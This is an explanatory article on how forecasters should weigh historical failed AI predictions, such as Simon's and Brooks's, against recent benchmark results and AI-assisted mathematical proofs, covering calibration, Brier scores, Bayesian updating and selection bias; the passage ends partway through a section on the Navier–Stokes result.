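# How forecasters should weigh past failed predictions about AI against recent benchmark results and firsthand experience

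## What the question is, and the terms needed to answer it

Forecasting artificial intelligence means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Researchers have published such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s. Many of the early ones predicted far more progress than occurred, while other forecasters predicted too little. Forecasters today can draw on this record of mistakes, and on test results and their own experience with current systems. The past record and the evidence from current systems often point to different forecasts, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give each.

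In an argument about AI forecasts in December 2026, one person might point out that Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who helped found AI research, wrongly predicted in the 1960s that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. The other might answer with that week's news. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two of the leading AI developers, announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both people have their facts right, so the question is what each fact is evidence for.

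Sources disagree about the deadline for Simon's widely cited sentence. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a page in an online catalogue of AI predictions, takes the sentence from a 1965 book and gives 1985 as its due date. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. In the strict sense, a failed prediction is a forecast with a checkable outcome and date that did not come true, and Simon's sentence qualifies on either date. His claim in a 1957 talk that the range of problems machines could handle would match the human range "in a visible future" does not qualify, because it has no checkable date.

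Muehlhauser also notes that Simon went on to say people would keep the jobs in which their relative advantage over machines was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had fully human-level machines in mind. That doubt is hard to reconcile with another line of Simon's from 1960, quoted in Langlois (2002), *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, which says that in "much less than twenty-five years" there would be the technical capability to substitute machines "for any and all human functions in organizations". Simon's claim about capability was therefore about as sweeping as his critics remember, but they usually leave out his separate forecast about the use of machines.

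### Three questions that people run together

In a 1960 paper, Simon wrote that a forecast that people will be able to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". Suppose, for example, that computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. Firms should then employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the machines are faster than both. Langlois, an economist writing in 2002, thought the paper's predictions had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about progress in AI research. If Langlois is right, Simon, in the same year, was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do but predicted fairly well how people would divide work with them.

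What AI can do now is a separate question, and the way to answer it is by testing. The cryptography finding is direct evidence on this question. Simon's failed prediction is irrelevant to it, because a prediction written in 1960 doesn't affect what a model did in 2026.

Both facts can help forecasters estimate what AI will be able to do by some future date. Simon, a leading expert, was wrong by decades about future AI capability, which is evidence about how well people make that kind of estimate. The cryptography finding helps only with further assumptions about how fast systems are improving and whether skill at this sort of mathematics comes with the skill being forecast.

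The effect of AI on the world depends on both capability and deployment, meaning how widely people use a system and with what result. Anthropic and OpenAI described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their own systems' switch to newer cryptographic standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. This change is already an effect of AI, and it resulted from a decision by people at the two companies. A forecaster who knew only what the models could do could only have guessed at it.

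Professional forecasters try to separate AI's capability from its deployment and its impact on society. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, researchers asked one panel about capability and social impact in separate questions. In an earlier round, they asked about deployment, specifically what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and the median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland explained that he had assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He guessed that the experts had assumed fast progress in AI would mean fast regulatory approval in city after city. He compared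 capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because capability builds up faster than people put it to use.

### Expecting too much and expecting too little

Failed predictions come in two directions, and board games supply a short example of each. In the same 1957 talk Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon had expected too much. That same year the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go, as the reporter recalled in a later article carried by the Deccan Herald. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Hut had expected too little. (Deep Blue and AlphaGo were both narrow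 systems, that is, AIs built for one task.)

Hut's remark is hard to score because he said "may", which doesn't tell us how likely he thought it was that Go would hold out for a century. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes the same problem with forecasts of human-level AI. One person who "predicts" a year means that the event is more likely than not by then, while another means that it is almost certain. They may also have different events in mind. In one series of interviews, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson took the question to be when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, while Pei Wang took it to be about machines that process information on roughly the same principles as humans.

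### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments deal with this by specifying the event in writing and asking for a probability. One dry day does not show that a 90% forecast of rain was wrong. But over many forecasts, an observer can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events given a 90% chance happen.

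The usual way to mark a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better:

- A forecast of 90%, and the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- A forecast of 90%, and the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The second score is 81 times the first, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. One who gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, averages (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09, which is far better despite the miss. A track record is this kind of scored history of both hits and misses, and it can look very different from a list of the misses alone.

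Squaring the gap means that exaggeration worsens a forecaster's score on average. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term and can bring the first down to zero only by stating p = q. If the true chance is 70%, for example, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25.

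Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone when to carry an umbrella. Forecasters get better Brier scores if they are also able to give higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones. People with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators first gave that name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

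Scores depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. For 2030 the median expert said 20.4% and Mayland said 40%. For 2027 Mayland said only 2%, having found that the Clay Institute's rules require it to wait at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the next day. Because of the two-year rule, the 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve as "no", and Mayland's 2% will then score a nearly perfect 0.0004. If the Clay Institute accepts an AI-assisted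 solution by 2030, the experts' 20.4% will score a poor 0.63 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. A forecaster can therefore score very well on a question about formal acceptance without having foreseen the capability behind it.

### Starting points and updates

To reach a figure like 20% or 40%, forecasters commonly begin with a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the present one, and look up the base rate, which is how often the event happened in that set. The choice of set can matter more than the arithmetic. When the panel made its forecasts in 2025, mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, since the prize began in 2000. Mayland's interviewer suggested reading this as one solution every 25 years or so, which would put the chance of another within five years at roughly 20%. Mayland objected that the problems are much older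 than the prize, around a hundred years on average by his estimate. One solution in a hundred years makes the five-year chance about 5%. Mayland's final forecast was far above both figures. The biggest influence on him was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away.

Moving from a starting point to a new figure in the light of evidence is called updating, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for against nine against. The rule is:

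new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say that one in ten cars brought to a garage with a humming noise has a worn wheel bearing, and that the hum changes pitch in corners for 80% of the cars with worn bearings and 20% of the others. A mechanic who hears the pitch change can calculate:

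prior odds 1 : 9 × likelihood ratio (80% ÷ 20% = 4) = new odds 4 : 9
probability of a worn bearing = 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

The pitch change is good evidence of a worn bearing, but the bearing is still probably not worn. If the hum had changed pitch equally often in both groups of cars, the ratio would have been 1, and the mechanic would have learned nothing from the change, however striking it sounded. Likewise, each of the two people arguing about AI has to say which hypothesis the fact they cite is meant to support, and how much less probable that fact would be if the hypothesis were false.

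### Benchmarks and firsthand evidence

Much of the recent evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. Because the tasks and the marking stay the same, anyone can compare models' scores or follow the best score from year to year. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems in tiers, and Mayland thought its top tier was a little closer to the Millennium problems than the questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The research organisation METR instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon of two hours at 50% means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two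 hours.

Firsthand evidence is what a person learns by using an AI system or watching it work. It may come from an afternoon watching a model write and repair a program, or from something far more unusual. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, meaning an AI that can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of code, and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. The code is public evidence, but Alpöge also has firsthand knowledge of how the work went. In Alpöge's account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the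 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), the mathematician steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. For everyone else that account is testimony. Simon also had firsthand evidence when he told an audience in 1957 that machines which think, learn and create already existed, because he had helped to write some of the first AI programs.

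## The case for discounting new AI forecasts because earlier ones failed

People who bring up Simon's missed deadline are usually making a more general argument. Many people predicted that human-level AI was near, and they were wrong. Those who predict it today have similar training and incentives, and they reason in similar ways. A listener should therefore discount their forecasts, either by expecting human-level AI later than they do or by being less sure of the date.

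Serious researchers have defended each step of this argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), a former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, wrote that people had overestimated AI "again and again, in the 1960's, in the 1980's", and were doing so once more. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suspected that recent predictions suffered from "the same biases and errors as their predecessors". Muehlhauser had encountered the conclusion that today's projections are probably too optimistic, and studied the field's history to test it.

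### The record of early forecasts

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 people would have a machine that could tackle the most difficult problems of science. Muehlhauser found that by 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which put the date 16 years later than his forecast of eight years before.

To see whether Good was typical, researchers needed a collection of forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong used some judgement to reduce each one to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer from a group of experts. AI Impacts points out in its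 *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

The predicted dates were widely scattered. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), put their standard deviation at 26 years, even after leaving out dates beyond 2100. Over a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

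Fifteen of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied had already failed by 2012. They plotted how many years ahead each of the fifteen had placed AI, and the graph looked much like the graphs for the other predictions. They called expert predictions "indistinguishable" from past failed ones only in this sense. They could not compare accuracy, because the dates in the other predictions had not yet arrived. They also had no successful predictions of AI's arrival to study, since any such prediction that comes due before human-level AI exists is wrong, however sensible it was. Until then, only forecasts that AI will not have arrived yet can prove correct.

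AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a further problem with Armstrong and Sotala's argument that forecasters' habits have not changed because failed predictions resemble the full set. Consider a simplified version of its example, in which one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty, in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. By the end of 2010, three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction have failed. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits never changed, because short predictions fall due first. For the two groups to match, the forecasters of 2010 would have had to favor shorter timelines than their predecessors, for instance by making six ten-year predictions, three twenty-year ones and no thirty-year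 ones. The resemblance is therefore, if anything, a sign that forecasters' habits changed.

A direct comparison restores some support for their conclusion. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. Only the six from before 1980 stood out, because all of them fell below the whole set's median of thirty years. The probability of that happening by chance is under 2%.

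But forecasters can say that AI is twenty years away decade after decade without ignoring the evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI depends on an idea whose timing nobody can predict, and gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has still not arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the forecaster's median is twenty years. If a decade goes by with no AI and no other news, the median is still twenty years from then.

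Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction between progress by "grind", which managers can schedule fairly well, and progress by insight, which they can't. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight that nobody could date, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. If AI depends on such insights, predicted dates could be too early or too late, so Armstrong and Sotala called for much greater uncertainty about every date rather than for later dates.

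Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording whether the person was an expert, and both agreed that this was an error. Several people, including Good and Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then re-sorted the data by field. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The numbers are small, but predictions do seem to differ with the forecaster's field.

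The collection also relies heavily on a few sources. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added a few missing ones, and ended up with 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

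Muehlhauser's reading of the history also suggests that Brooks's "again and again" is too broad. On his account, there was one long episode of over-optimism about human-level AI, followed by a commercial boom with more modest aims. Expectations of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure, and the MIRI collection contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions on narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated expectations might lead to a collapse of support.

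Some of the best-known quotations from the early period are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter complained of imaginary quotations. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially" solved within a generation, so he was too optimistic even if the *Life* quotation is false.

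### Why today's forecasters might repeat the mistake

Even careful forecasters could be too early as a group, because of who makes forecasts and which ones get published. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. Experts would then lean towards early dates because they were already optimistic when they entered the field.

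AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes how published predictions can skew toward early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years usually has a more surprising and urgent subject to write about than someone who expects it in a century. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others may not, in which case anyone who later searches the books will find only early dates. People who collect predictions can add to the bias. Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The MIRI collection originally included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

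AI Impacts tried to measure both effects. It compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, while the rest gave roughly the same ones. It concluded that publication makes the median date less than a decade too early. For groups full of optimists, such as AGI researchers, it put the effect at around two decades. These corrections are useful for predictions that people volunteered, mostly looking decades ahead, but forecasters can't simply add twenty years to a forecast about 2028. Panels like the Forecasting Research Institute's also need less correction for publication, because their members answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say. Even with these biases, AI Impacts thought AI predictions were "still potentially fairly informative".

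Another reason to doubt AI forecasts is that the forecasters get so little practice. People become good judges when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for an answer. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers were leading experts, some of whom had designed computers, and they expected a significant advance in a single summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He argued from a pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, so people have been making the case for a discount for over sixty years. Armstrong and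 colleagues write that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by every reasonable standard, yet he was right.

Brooks believed that forecasters kept making the mistake partly because they extended trends too far. From 2003 to 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The doubling stopped once people could carry all their music. Brooks also thought that almost everyone underestimates how long deployment takes. A driverless van covered 20 kilometres of German public freeway in 1987, but thirty years later no company had deployed such vehicles.

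People also tend to assume that a machine that does one thing well has the other abilities of a person who does it well. Someone who can caption a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" can also tell you whether a Frisbee is edible, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could not. That example is now dated, because general-purpose models can do both.

Brooks's essay opens its list of mistakes with the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks thought both errors probably applied to AI.

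### How Brooks's own predictions have fared

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Few critics of other people's forecasts have opened their own to checking in this way. Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. In a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks scored seven more items whose dates had not yet passed.

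| Prediction from January 2018 | Date given | Brooks's assessment by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in general use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | Not yet shown |
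| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early |

Brooks's caution about robots and deployment looks justified. In 2025 Waymo, the leading US driverless taxi company, served five major cities, and Brooks expected ten by the end of 2026. But most of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than", so they can fail only if the event comes early. A prediction that a robot will reach the market "no earlier than 2028" would count as a success even if the robot arrived in 2060. Brooks admits this about two predictions of people on Mars, which now look wildly optimistic but will still count as "not wrong". None of the predictions includes a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

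Brooks also grades his own predictions. Large language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge might not have accepted them as the breakthrough "beyond" deep learning that he predicted. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the breakthrough would be language models. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a product seems to do what he said would take longer but, for example, relies on hidden human helpers. That can be a fair distinction, but it lets him claim accuracy where others would see a miss.

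The list contains very little about mathematics, programming or writing. In the 2017 essay, Brooks did write that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this as a sign of how far off self-improving AI was. General-purpose models now write and repair whole programs. Brooks gave no date for the remark, so it was never included in the scorecard.

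### Hand-picked failures and fair samples

In a 2024 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticized a cruder form of the argument, which holds that people who fear AI are wrong because people once wrongly feared that coffee would cause great harm. Alexander answered that other fears came true, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He found the same flaw in an example he had once liked, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The example shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible, which people already knew, but it shows almost nothing about whether superintelligent AI is possible.

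How strongly an example supports a claim depends on how the speaker found it. Alexander illustrates this with someone who argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, the tanks show only that Russia leads in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects, which was nearly certain anyway. If the speaker came across the fact by chance, it is slight evidence that Russia will win.

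A failed forecast is weak evidence that AI forecasts are unreliable if someone picked it because it failed. Suppose a person searches twenty past forecasts for a failure. If each had a 20% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If each had an 80% chance of failing, it is practically 100%. The person will almost certainly find a failure in either case, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 and is almost no evidence of which failure rate is right. If a single forecast drawn at random turned out to have failed, the likelihood ratio would be 80 ÷ 20 = 4. People who quote Simon, or the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, have usually picked the case because it failed. The same is true of people who quote Hut on Go to support the opposite view.

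Readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to save the argument by restating it as a rule of thumb. They suggested that the coffee story might be meant to remind people that long-range predictions usually fail, or that threats usually come to nothing when the person announcing them gains from being believed. Such a rule could be sound, but it depends on a base rate that someone has to measure.

Discounting new AI forecasts because earlier ones failed requires a fair sample of earlier forecasts from a well-defined class. The collector must define the class before looking at the outcomes, then include every forecast in it or draw at random. The sample must cover people who said "not by then" and people who would have kept quiet if nobody had asked. Ten statements by one futurist can't count as ten independent cases. To avoid the problem in Armstrong and Sotala's graphs, the collector should also compare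 forecasts made at the same time and wait until most of their predicted dates have passed.

The closest thing to an unselected sample of forecasts from AI's early decades is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers to reach the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. No machine had reached that level in all areas by 1992 or 2022, when those periods ended. So nearly 60% of the respondents, who were not chosen for being wrong, expected it too soon.

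This survey is better evidence of over-optimism than any number of quotations from Simon, but the over-optimism it shows is milder. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, and some of those who chose 20 to 50 years may turn out to have been only slightly early. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence. It also covered only one group at one time, so many of the scientists may have been wrong for the same reason. To apply the result today, a forecaster still has to argue that current experts work from equally poor information.

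### Warnings that AI will be catastrophic

People make a similar argument about warnings of danger from AI. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf" problem in which people were starting to discount safety advocates' warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end. The investor Sarah Guo said at the same event that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. The fears she had in mind were smaller than that, such as Victorian doctors' worry that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad and New Yorkers' protests against overhead electric wires after one killed a repairman in 1889.

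A warning about AI can count as a failed prediction only if it gave a date that has passed. The best-known warnings of 2023 didn't say when a catastrophe would happen. The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the Center for AI Safety's statement called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting development down. Hinton did give a range that year, of five to twenty years for AI smarter than people, but that is a forecast of capability, and it can't fail before 2043.

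Some other supposed false alarms were warnings about lesser harms or proposals for precautions. OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and similar misuse, but critics now cite the delay as if the company had expected a disaster. Critics also count proposals for regulation as predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, although Meta had already released one above the lower figure. The threshold was probably too low, and proposals like it damaged their supporters' credibility, but proposing a precaution against an unlikely disaster is different from predicting that it will happen. A claim that every model above 10²³ operations risked sudden extinction is much closer to a false alarm. Critics say the protest group StopAI made this claim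 and later removed it from its website, but the attribution is unconfirmed.

Most of these warnings are about systems more capable than any that existed at the time. People who fear superintelligent AI and people who don't would both have expected the world to survive the release of an ordinary chatbot, so its survival isn't evidence for either view. But critics are right to complain about warnings without dates, which can never fail and so can't give forecasters a track record.

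A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong when the date changed. Readers of Astral Codex Ten cited this as a disaster averted that people now remember as a false alarm. One of them had expected serious damage despite the repairs, because roughly half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare. Those businesses had very few problems either, and the reader still did not know why.

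## The case for letting recent results outweigh the old record

A fair sample of past forecasts would show how often people misjudge what AI will do. But many arguments about AI concern what it can do now, which should be judged by testing.

Before anyone has tested a system, an old failed prediction does bear on what it can do, though only indirectly. The failure suggests that people who forecast AI tend to expect too much. If they do, someone who says that a new system has some ability is less likely to be right. Once a tester has watched the system succeed, nobody needs to rely on what forecasters tend to do. Philosophers call this "screening off", a term they owe to Hans Reichenbach. A test result screens off the old record if, for anyone who knows the result, learning the record doesn't change the probability that the system has the ability:

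P(ability | test result and old record) = P(ability | test result)

Put in terms of Bayes' rule, the old record has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the result is known.

At the start of 1997, Simon's failed prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 was some reason to doubt anyone who said a computer was about to beat the champion. In May, Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. After that, the earlier failures were no reason to doubt that a machine could beat a world champion.

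The equation holds exactly only when the test settles the matter. If some doubt remains, the record still counts a little, because it affected what people believed beforehand. Suppose that before the match one person gave a 40% chance that Deep Blue was as strong as the champion, while another, impressed by the old failures, gave 10%. Say that a win was 100 times more probable if the machine was that strong than if it was not:

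- 2 : 3 × 100 = 200 : 3, or about 99%
- 1 : 9 × 100 = 100 : 9, or about 92%

One win cuts the gap between them from 30 percentage points to about 7. A second win, if it were equally strong and independent evidence, would put both above 99.9%.

Someone also has to have actually seen the ability. The 1970 *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation described the Stanford robot Shakey hurrying from office to office. Muehlhauser cites Bert Raphael, one of the researchers, who said the team was changing computers throughout the reporter's visit and never demonstrated anything. According to one history of the field, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. A reader who had only the article was right to discount it because of the history of exaggerated claims.

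The software engineer Dan Luu holds a modest version of the view. Luu reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022, found both the predictions and the reasoning generally wrong, and has little faith in optimistic forecasters. But in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu describes an "extremely boring" position on AI, which is that when something is already happening, people who say it can never happen are probably wrong. This counts against people who deny what others can already observe, but someone who says that AI will spread slowly or cost too much can agree with it. Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, wrote in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Anyone could check that claim by giving the old and new models the same tasks.

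### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went well beyond Luu's maxim in November 2026. Patel had long argued that AI models lacked basic learning abilities, which limited how much useful work they could do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described companies building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Some people were enthusiastic about this training, which relies on tasks with checkable outcomes, and also expected a humanlike learner soon. Patel thought these views were inconsistent, since such a learner would make the training obsolete.

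Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

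Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. According to Patel, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and a year later they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 a model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, models were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though sceptics could say that nobody had seriously tried those problems or that similar solutions had already been published. OpenAI's agents then solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

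Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. But Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new idea like group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why they work.

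Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many people in the field had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to speed up training and carry information across long passages. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field needed someone persistent enough to connect published ideas, as AI models have been doing so well in mathematics.

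Cindy Wu objected that before a system can improve a score, someone has to define a score it can't game, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that AI research already has such measures, including how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Patel also cited a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the data improvement came from filtering and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields.

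This is a good answer for the early stage of training, when researchers are trying to improve text prediction itself. It is less convincing for abilities that are hard to score. Patel said in the same discussion that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor", and a lab can't learn how to fix that from a text-prediction score alone.

### What the mathematical results establish

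The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, even if the fluid begins at rest and the force acting on it stays smooth. About 10,000 AI agents, working at once and exchanging messages, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

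People at OpenAI steered the work. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, so the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

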